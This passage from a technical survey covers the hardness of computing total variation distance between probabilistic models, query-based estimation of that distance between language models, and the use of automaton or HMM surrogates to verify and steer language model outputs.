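The absolute value makes this sum hard to compute. Without it, the forward algorithm could add up the differences, but they would cancel to zero. A product of two automata can compute the sum of squared differences, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))², in polynomial time, but this sum is a poor measure of distance when outputs are long. For example, if P outputs 0 followed by 99 fair bits and Q outputs 1 followed by 99 fair bits, the models have no output in common and their distance is 1, yet the sum of squares is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

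Rune Lyngsø and Christian Pedersen proved in 2002 that computing the distance between two hidden Markov models is NP-hard. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) strengthened this to #P-hardness by reducing from the problem of counting the strings that a nondeterministic automaton accepts.

The property that "Alice" and "Bob" occur two positions apart illustrates the proof. As before, 32 of the 81 four-word texts have the property, and they have 36 accepting paths, here in an automaton with six states. Two models each write four random words and then one extra symbol:

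- P ends with "?" with probability 1/6⁴ = 1/1,296, and with "−" otherwise.
- Q picks one of the six states at random at each word. It ends with "+" if its choices form an accepting path, and with "−" otherwise. A text with k accepting paths therefore gets "+" with probability k/1,296.

P gives a higher probability than Q to the 81 outputs that end with "?", and to the four outputs in which "−" follows a text with two accepting paths. In units of 1/(81 · 1,296), the distance is 81 + 4 = 85. The forward algorithm can count the 36 accepting paths, and subtracting them from 85 leaves 49, the number of texts without the property. The number of texts with the property is therefore 81 − 49 = 32. So computing the distance is enough to count the texts with the property, which is a #P-hard problem in general.

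The proof works only if the error is smaller than about 1/(81 · 1,296), and this limit shrinks exponentially as the texts get longer. Kiefer also shows that sampling can estimate the distance to within ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, provided the HMMs can't revisit a state, which limits the length of their output.

If outputs can have any length, no algorithm can decide whether the distance is greater than a given threshold. Kiefer proves this by reduction from the undecidable problem of whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any string with probability above 1/2. In the proof, one model, P, writes a random string and then "+" or "?" with equal probability. The other, Q, writes a random string from the same distribution, runs the automaton on it, and ends with "+" if the automaton accepts and "−" if it rejects. Q gives a string followed by "+" more probability than P does exactly when the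 automaton accepts that string with probability above 1/2. If such a string exists, the distance is greater than 1 minus the probability that Q ends with "+", and otherwise it equals that value. The value is easy to compute, so an algorithm that could decide whether the distance exceeds it would solve the undecidable problem.

An algorithm can still compute the distance to any desired accuracy, but it can't always tell whether the distance is exactly at the threshold or slightly above it.

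The exact total variation distance between two models is hard to compute even when each model writes n independent bits, each with its own probability. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*. They use the distance to count the strings that have a given probability v. Suppose the bits are 1 with probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7, so the odds are 2, 3 and 6. The strings 110 and 001 both have probability 1/14, because 2 · 3 = 6. Counting the strings with probability v therefore means counting the subsets of the odds that have a given product, which is #P-hard.

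A good estimate is much easier to compute for these memoryless models. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the distance to within any chosen relative error. But *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that this kind of estimate is NP-hard to compute for Bayesian networks, even when each variable depends on only a few others.

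### Comparing an automaton with a neural network

Researchers sometimes extract an automaton from a trained neural network because the automaton is easier to analyse. They then need to know how closely it matches the network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies this comparison for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a fixed number of internal values.

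| Recurrent network | Question | Text length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU units, exact fractions, total probability may not be 1 | Does every text have the same weight in both? | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| The same | The same | At most m tokens | EXP-hard |
| Any computable units, total probability 1 | Does some text's probability differ by more than c? | Unlimited | Decidable |
| The same, even with 2-bit numbers | The same | At most m tokens | NP-hard |

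A recurrent network that computes with exact fractions of unlimited length can simulate any computer program, because one number can store a whole stack of bits in its digits. Marzouk and de la Higuera use this to prove undecidability. They compare such a network with a one-state automaton that writes a's and stops with probability 1/2 at each step. The network simulates a program and gives the same next-token probabilities as the automaton until the program halts, when one unit changes from 0 to 1 and alters those probabilities. The two are therefore equal exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. No algorithm can compute any distance between them either, since a distance of zero would mean they are equal.

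With a limit of m tokens, the problem is EXP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. It therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. But in the proof, running time is a function of the number of *digits* in m. The proof uses only texts made of a's, so there is one text of each length, and a program can compare them all by running the network for m steps. This result therefore doesn't make the check impractical for outputs of realistic length.

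If the network's probabilities are guaranteed to add up to 1, however, a program can check in finite time whether the two models' probabilities for any text differ by more than c. It compares the models on one text after another until those texts account for more than 1 − c of the probability in both. Every remaining text has a probability below c in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The check may take a very long time.

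The NP-hardness proof encodes a formula in an automaton with randomly chosen clauses, much like the HMM whose most probable output is NP-hard to find. The network's output in this proof does not depend on its input, so a one-state automaton could replace the network. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton it is compared with.

### Estimating the distance with queries

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, ask how many queries it takes to estimate the distance between two language models to within an additive error ε. A query submits a prefix to one of the models. They consider three kinds of access:

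- **Exact probabilities.** The query returns the probabilities of all next tokens, as a forward pass does.
- **Samples.** The query returns one random next token.
- **Noisy probabilities.** The query returns next-token probabilities that are right on average but vary from call to call, with relative variance σ².

The table gives their results for outputs of n tokens, without constants and logarithmic factors. K is the largest number of tokens that can follow a single prefix. The example uses n = 100, K = 20, ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.019.

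| Access | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary | Example, enough | Example, necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 41,000 | 40,000 |
| Samples | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 80 million | 800,000 |

With exact probabilities, the verifier draws outputs x from P, scores each one under both models, and averages the quantity

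max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

This average equals the distance, because weighting each term by P(x) gives the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the outputs that P makes more probable. Importance sampling also uses a ratio of probabilities, but here each term lies between 0 and 1, so no rare output can dominate the result. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 outputs are then enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. For outputs of 100 tokens, that takes about 150,000 forward passes.

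No method can do fundamentally better. In the proof, the first few bits of an output select one of many blocks, and each block has its own secret sequence of bits that both models output next. Then the models either both output a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, or output opposite bits. The distance between the models is the fraction of blocks where they output opposite bits. Estimating that fraction to within ε takes about 1/ε² blocks, and each block takes about n queries because a query reveals only about one bit of the secret sequence.

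With samples, the verifier has to estimate every next-token probability by sampling repeatedly at the same position. With r draws per position, the relative variance is about K/r for one token and nK/r for the whole output. So r has to be at least about nK, and a single output takes at least about n²K queries. A straightforward version needs even more draws to remove the bias, and takes n²K/ε⁴ queries in total, or 32 billion in the example.

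Price and colleagues reduce this with multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many crude estimates with a few more accurate ones. They first estimate the distance from many outputs, using relatively few draws per position. On half as many outputs, they compute the estimate with the original number of draws and again with twice as many, and add the average difference as a correction. They then repeat this, doubling the number of draws each time. Each correction takes twice as many draws per output as the one before but varies less, so it needs fewer outputs.

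The lower bound for samples uses two models that nearly always write 0. At each step, each model has a 1/n chance of writing a token from its own hidden distribution over the K − 1 other tokens, after which it writes only 0s. To estimate the distance between the models, the verifier has to estimate the distance between the two hidden distributions, which takes about K/ε² draws from them. Only one query in n produces such a draw, so the total is about nK/ε². This is a factor of n below the upper bound, and nobody knows whether the example needs closer to 800,000 queries or 80 million.

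Earlier methods for this kind of access needed far more queries. According to Price and colleagues, the estimator in *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (2023) takes on the order of n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the vocabulary size. For Qwen's 151,643 tokens, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ queries in the example. If one of the two distributions is known, *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) reduces this to n²m/ε⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁴.

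Noisy probabilities include the other two cases. If σ is zero, the probabilities are exact. A sampled token can be treated as a very noisy set of probabilities, with 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and its relative variance is below K. Real noise is much smaller. Price and colleagues measured σ = 0.019 for one server setting, which adds only about 4 per cent to the example. At that noise level, the noise term exceeds the other term only for outputs longer than about 2,800 tokens. The bound assumes that repeated queries have independent errors, which is only approximately true of real servers.

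All these methods require choosing the prefix. A chat service that returns only complete replies gives much weaker access. A verifier may need about 2^(n/2) complete outputs, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100, just to decide whether an unknown model over n bits is identical to a known one or far from it. For example, the known model might write n fair bits, while the unknown one writes only a random half of the possible strings, all with equal probability. Samples from the two models look the same until some output repeats, which is unlikely before about 2^(n/2) draws. The test can be easier when the known model has a simple structure, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows for weighted automata.

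This limit doesn't apply to comparing a single known property, such as whether a reply contains an address, because the verifier can sample both models and compare how often the property occurs. The distance is harder to estimate because it depends on the event whose probability differs most between the models, and nobody knows in advance which event that is.

### Identical weights on two serving engines

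Price and colleagues used their method to compare vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Both ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B with the same weights and sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Each program generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint."

The estimated distance was 0.586. Someone who saw one of these stories and knew all the probabilities could tell which program produced it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The standard error from sampling is at most about 0.016, so chance can't explain the result.

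Half of this distance comes from many small differences in rounding. The two programs' log probabilities for a token typically differed by about 0.05. If such differences are independent, they add up to about 1.1 over 500 tokens, so the probabilities of the whole text differ by a factor of three. The other half, 0.29, comes from texts that contain a token one program can't produce. When two tokens are almost tied for twentieth place, rounding determines which of them each program excludes.

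The distance therefore depends strongly on the cut-off:

| Tokens kept at each step | Distance | Part due to excluded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The distance also depends on the prompt. It was only 0.37 for a request to write code, apparently because each token in code is more predictable to the model, and the programs differ less on tokens that are nearly certain.

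Servers process requests in batches, and batch size also affects rounding. When Price and colleagues rescored the same stories in batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of 512, the estimate fell to 0.363 and 0.423. Batch size may not explain the whole drop, because the new scores also kept the top 100 tokens instead of the top 20.

The scores are easy to get wrong. Both programs have a built-in function that scores a given text, but it calculates probabilities differently from text generation. SGLang's function gave probability zero to 37 per cent of the texts that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues instead made each program generate the text again, forced it to choose the given token at every step, and recorded the probabilities it had computed. Noise can also make a program seem to differ from itself. Scoring each text several times and averaging the results corrects for this, and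 a distance that remains after many repetitions is real.

Developers more often measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outputs from P. It is convenient because it splits into a sum over tokens. But it is infinite if Q gives probability zero to even one output that P can write, and the cut-off at 20 tokens produces many such outputs here. Replacing the zeros with a small constant makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the constant. Changing the constant from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would add 13.8 for every excluded token, and so at least 4 to the divergence, averaged over the two directions. The total variation distance counts an output that Q can't write only in proportion to its probability under P. But this distance can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between models that are very different and models that share no outputs.

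The experiment would have been impractical without access to probabilities. In a typical story, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so estimating that probability from samples would take more than 1,000 draws at that position alone. In a test on artificial models a known distance apart, estimating the distance to a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with samples as with exact probabilities.

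Two programs at a distance of 0.586 can be equally likely to write harmful text. The event that separates these two best is a huge collection of stories that one program makes slightly more likely, and the difference for any property of practical interest may be tiny. But the distance alone can't prove that it is tiny. If a verifier had proved that the probability of a leak was at most 0.001 with vLLM, the distance would guarantee only that it was at most 0.587 with SGLang.

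## Can a simpler model be verified in place of the original?

A verifier can replace a language model with a simpler one, called a surrogate, compute the probability of an event exactly for the surrogate, and add the distance between the two models as a margin of error. This method is sound, but over long texts the distance between even very similar models is large, so the margin is usually too wide to certify anything about rare events. Surrogates are much more useful for steering a model's output than for verifying it.

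### How the error carries over

For every event E,

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ d(P, Q),

where d is the total variation distance. This follows directly from the definition, because d is the largest such difference over all events.

If Q is a hidden Markov model (HMM) and a small deterministic automaton tests for the property, the forward algorithm computes Q(E). The main question is then how large the distance is. Surrogates are usually trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up over the tokens of a text. Suppose it averages 0.02 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). This is a very good surrogate, since it typically gives each token of the original's texts a probability only 2 per cent lower than the original does. Over 100 tokens, the divergence is still 2 nats. Two standard inequalities turn this into a limit on the distance:

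Pinsker: d ≤ √(KL/2) = 1
Bretagnolle–Huber: d ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) ≈ 0.93

Pinsker's bound is uninformative here, because it is at least 1 and the distance never exceeds 1. With the other bound, a verifier who finds that Q(E) is zero can conclude only that P(E) is at most 0.93.

The true distance may be smaller than these limits, but it is often still large. If P generates 100 fair bits and Q generates each bit as 1 with probability 0.6, the divergence is only 0.0204 nats per bit. But the output has at most 55 ones with probability 0.86 under P and 0.18 under Q, so the distance is about 0.69.

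To certify with Pinsker's bound that a leak has a probability below 0.001, the verifier would need a divergence below 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole text. That is 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token, a million times less than in the example. Events that depend only on the first few tokens are easier to certify, because only those tokens contribute to the error. For the first five tokens, the divergence is 0.1 and the margin is 0.22, so the bound can still show that a common opening is common.

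A stronger condition would also cover rare events. Suppose that after every prefix, P gives each token at most eᶜ times the probability Q gives it. Then for outputs of L tokens, P(E) is at most e^(cL) · Q(E). With c = 0.05 and L = 100, the factor e^(cL) is about 148, so an event with probability 10⁻⁶ under Q has probability at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ under P. But training controls only an average over typical texts, not the ratio after every prefix.

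Measuring the distance by sampling rarely helps with a single property, because the same outputs from P would give a direct estimate of P(E) with a similar statistical error and no added margin. A surrogate is more useful if someone can prove a bound on the distance, or if the verifier wants one margin that covers every event, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### From attention to a recurrent network

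*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a way to build a surrogate for a transformer with one attention layer. The method rewrites attention as a recurrent network, then converts that network into a weighted automaton.

Attention compares the current token's query vector q with the key vector kᵢ of each token so far, and averages the tokens' value vectors vᵢ:

Σ vᵢ · e^(q·kᵢ) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ).

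A recurrent network can compute this by keeping a running total of the weights and a running average of the values. (The paper's formulas divide by the total again at the end, which is a mistake. For two tokens with weight 1 and values 2 and 4, they give 1.5 instead of 3.)

However, q is the query of the last token, so the network needs that token before it can process the first one, and it has to start again whenever the text grows. The construction therefore shows how to compute one attention output in a single pass with little memory, but not that the transformer is equivalent to one recurrent network that can process any text.

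This gap is easy to close for the paper's one-layer model. Each query depends only on its own token, so a network can run one copy of the recurrence for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, it would store about 38 million numbers. In deeper transformers, a token's query also depends on all the text before it, so there are far too many possible queries to run a copy for each.

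*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) separates the query from the keys by expanding the exponential as a power series. Each term is then a recurrence that works for any query. But for vectors of d numbers, the nth term needs memory proportional to dⁿ, and exact attention needs infinitely many terms.

### From a table of probabilities to an automaton

The second step doesn't depend on the first. It uses only the number that the network assigns to each text, so a verifier could use the transformer's own text probabilities instead.

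These numbers go into a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each beginning p and a column for each ending s. The entry is the probability of the combined text ps. For the automaton that writes a or b with probability 0.4 each and stops with probability 0.2, the table starts like this:

| Beginning | Ending: none | Ending: a | Ending: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
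| b | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the table has rank 1. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling (2021)* states the general theorem that a weighted automaton can represent a function on texts exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank. That rank is also the smallest possible number of states, so one state is enough here, and the weight for writing a is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

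For larger tables, the method in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* works as follows.

1. Fill the table for all beginnings and endings of up to θ tokens.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of rank-1 tables in order of importance. Keep the first r.
3. For each token a, fill a second table with the probabilities of the texts p·a·s. Project it onto the r directions from step 2 to get the automaton's transition matrix for a.

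The paper's error theorem bounds the automaton's error on any one text of up to θ tokens by a polynomial factor times η, the largest discarded singular value. But the distance between the models is the sum of these errors over all texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts, so the error on each would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁵ to guarantee a total below 0.1. To cover longer texts, the theorem adds twice their total probability under the original model to the bound. This assumes that the automaton gives them no more weight than the original does, which the construction doesn't ensure.

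A small η can also be misleading. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. In the part of the table with 20-bit beginnings and endings, each row has one nonzero entry, 2⁻²⁰, in a different column from the others. This part has rank 2²⁰, so an exact automaton needs at least a million states. The singular values of this part are all 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶, so keeping only 1,000 of them gives a tiny η but preserves less than 0.1 per cent of the probability.

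The full table is also very large. With 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries for θ = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for θ = 2. The paper therefore contains no experiments, and it suggests that any automaton-based method will face a similar trade-off.

The table's rank is a deeper problem than its size. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata (2018)* points out that a suitable smaller block of the table is enough if it has the same rank as the whole. If the rank were 1,000, a block with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns could contain all the information needed to find the states. But the copying example shows that the rank itself can be exponential, in which case any sufficient block is exponentially large too.

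### Testing the automaton against the model

The same paper gives an identity test, which compares samples from an unknown model with a known weighted automaton. The test sets a length θ that the automaton's outputs rarely exceed. It rejects the model if too many samples are longer than θ, and otherwise compares the remaining samples with the automaton's probabilities.

The formula for θ wrongly uses log(1 − ρ), where ρ is the spectral radius. It should use log ρ, because the probability that a text is longer than n tokens shrinks like ρⁿ. For a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.99 after each token, the paper's formula gives θ = 1 when the permitted tail is 0.1. But 98 per cent of this automaton's texts are longer than one token, and θ has to be about 229.

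No test based on samples can meet the theorem's guarantee of accepting every model whose distance from the automaton is below ε and rejecting every model whose distance is above ε. (The paper's distance is twice the total variation distance.) The tester the paper uses for the short texts distinguishes only distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, and it may give either answer for anything in between. Once the long texts are included, a model at a distance of almost 5ε/3 could still pass.

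The number of samples the test requires grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts of up to θ tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it requires on the order of 100 million samples, so the test is practical only for very short texts or very small vocabularies.

### Learning automata by asking questions

Another method builds an automaton one state at a time, adding a state only when the evidence requires it. This relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses as background. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation gets the same yes-or-no answer after both. The smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each group of equivalent prefixes.

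Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied this idea to recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (2017)*. They used an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

1. Run the network on short texts, and group the prefixes that get the same answers for every ending tried so far.
2. Build an automaton with one state per group.
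3. Search for a text on which the automaton and the network disagree. If there is one, use it to split a group, and repeat.

If the network accepts texts with an even number of b's, it accepts the empty text and "a" but rejects "b". This gives two groups and the correct two-state automaton.

The search for a disagreement is the weak point, because failing to find one doesn't prove that the two are equal. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav compared the automaton with a coarse partition of the network's internal states, which they refined when the two conflicted. Franz Mayr, Sergio Yovine and their co-authors used random texts instead, which gives a statistical guarantee. If 300 random texts show no disagreement, the two disagree with probability below 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence. (Repeating the check for several candidate automata takes somewhat more texts.)

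Replacing the test with a simpler one can save a lot of work when the model is tractable but the test is a neural network. Suppose an HMM writes the texts and a recurrent classifier labels them. The verifier can extract an automaton from the classifier and compute the automaton's exact acceptance probability under the HMM. The classifier's acceptance probability differs from the automaton's by at most the probability that the two disagree on a text. Getting within 0.01 takes 300 sampled texts if the two agree on all of them, compared with 18,445 for sampling the classifier directly.

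For a language model, the learner has to group prefixes by their next-token probabilities, which are almost never exactly equal. Matching probabilities within a tolerance can give inconsistent groups. If the tolerance is 0.05, then 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.58. Mayr, Yovine and their co-authors avoid this by grouping probabilities that round to the same value. But the rounding errors accumulate over the text, and the copying model still needs more than a million states.

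### Accurate surrogates can be just as hard to sum

Real language models do have some simple structure in their logits. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each combination of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that next token after the beginning and continuation. Low-rank tables approximate these tables well for a wide range of open models. The structure was missing in an untrained model and appeared early in training.

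A model whose logit table has exact rank d is equivalent to a simple machine that keeps d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on each new token, and applies a softmax to get the next-token probabilities. The machine resembles a weighted automaton, but the added softmax makes it much more powerful. It can copy 20 bits almost perfectly with 21 numbers because it can store each bit separately.

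The companion paper *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a model of low logit rank from its logits, and bounds the total variation distance between the learned model and the original. The theorem also covers models that are only approximately low-rank, provided the approximation error falls quickly as the rank grows. In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo2, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, with rank 4,000, learned from a small model trained on children's stories. The learned model wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

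Even a perfect surrogate of this kind wouldn't make event probabilities easy to compute. The problem can be hard when the surrogate's state has only two numbers. One such surrogate writes m fair bits, keeps the number 1 in one coordinate, and adds a given whole number wᵢ to the other whenever bit i is 1. It then writes "yes" with probability close to 1 if the total is above a threshold, and close to 0 otherwise. Computing the probability of "yes" is #P-hard, as it is for a single artificial neuron that reads fair bits.

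If the table of *probabilities* has low rank, both steps are easy. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that learns any such model, including any HMM, from queries about its conditional probabilities. But the logits can have low rank when the probabilities don't, as in the copying model.

### Steering with a distilled hidden Markov model

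Researchers have also trained HMMs directly on a language model's output, a process called distillation. They use the HMM to make the language model satisfy a constraint E, by choosing each token with probability proportional to

P(token | prefix) · Q(E | prefix, token).

The HMM Q supplies the second factor, which is hard to compute for the language model P.

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), Zhang, Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model (HMM) with 4,096 states to approximate GPT2-large. Training took 40 rounds, each with 200,000 new texts of 32 tokens. According to *Norm-Q* (2025), an HMM of this size has about 223 million parameters, compared with 774 million for GPT2-large. Most of the HMM's parameters are the probabilities of the 50,257 tokens in each state.

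*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* scaled the method up in a system called Ctrl-G. Its HMM had 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters, and was trained on 5 million texts generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. In one test, Ctrl-G had to insert text into a story, sometimes with required phrases, a required length or both. The table compares it with GPT-4. An insertion counts as satisfactory if it meets the constraints and human raters rated it above 3 out of 5.

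| Inserting text under constraints | Ctrl-G | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met | 100% | 36% |
| Satisfactory overall | 79% | 24% |

When the task was to continue a story instead, raters preferred GPT-4's writing, giving it an average score of 4.40 compared with 4.08, but GPT-4 met the constraints only 57 per cent of the time.

Ctrl-G always meets the constraint, even though its HMM is only a rough copy of the language model. The HMM gives probability zero to any token that would make the constraint impossible to meet. Which tokens get zero depends on the automaton that describes the constraint, not on how well the HMM predicts text. A better HMM mainly improves the writing. Zhang and colleagues found that text quality rose as training improved the HMM's fit to GPT2-large.

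Steering also depends only on the relative sizes of the HMM's estimates. Suppose the language model gives two possible next tokens probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the true chances of meeting the constraint after them are 0.01 and 0.02. If the HMM's estimates are 0.001 and 0.002, the steered probabilities are exactly right, because both estimates are ten times too small and the shared factor cancels. But a verifier who used the HMM to compute the overall probability of meeting the constraint would get 0.0014 instead of 0.014.

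Control and verification can call for different training. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* deliberately let an HMM overfit to the mathematics problems used in one training run, because this gave better control on those problems. Verifying such an HMM would reveal little about how the language model responds to other prompts.

A developer can still get a guarantee by deploying the steered system instead of the original model. If the constraint is that no address from a fixed list appears, the steered system's probability of writing one is zero by construction. The guarantee doesn't apply to the original model.

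A verifier can also use the steered system as a proposal for importance sampling. The HMM's errors then don't bias the estimate, as long as the steered system can produce every output that has the property and that the original model can produce. But the errors make the importance weights vary more, and the samples may still miss important outputs.

### Approximating the model around one sample

Automata can't express properties such as toxicity or politeness, which researchers usually test with a neural classifier. *TRACE Back from the Future (2025)* keeps a distilled HMM and uses it to estimate how likely the finished text is to have such a property. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* instead builds a new, much simpler surrogate at every step:

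1. For each likely next token, draw one possible continuation s.
2. Treat the positions of the continuation as independent, and give each one the token probabilities that fit the rest of s.
3. Replace the classifier with a straight-line approximation around s, based on its gradient.
4. Compute the average of this approximation over all texts in the simplified distribution. This requires only the average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the classifier.

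The researchers tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 prompts, with ten continuations each. Ordinary sampling produced at least one toxic continuation for 149 prompts. Choosing the best of several samples reduced this to 11, and the new method reduced it to one. The same classifier both steered the model and scored the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

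The average can be a badly wrong estimate of an event's probability. Suppose a continuation has 20 positions, each with a 5 per cent chance of a banned word, and the classifier outputs 1 if any banned word appears and 0 otherwise. If s contains no banned word and the classifier is flat around it, the gradient and the estimate are both zero. But the true probability, even under the simplified distribution, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.
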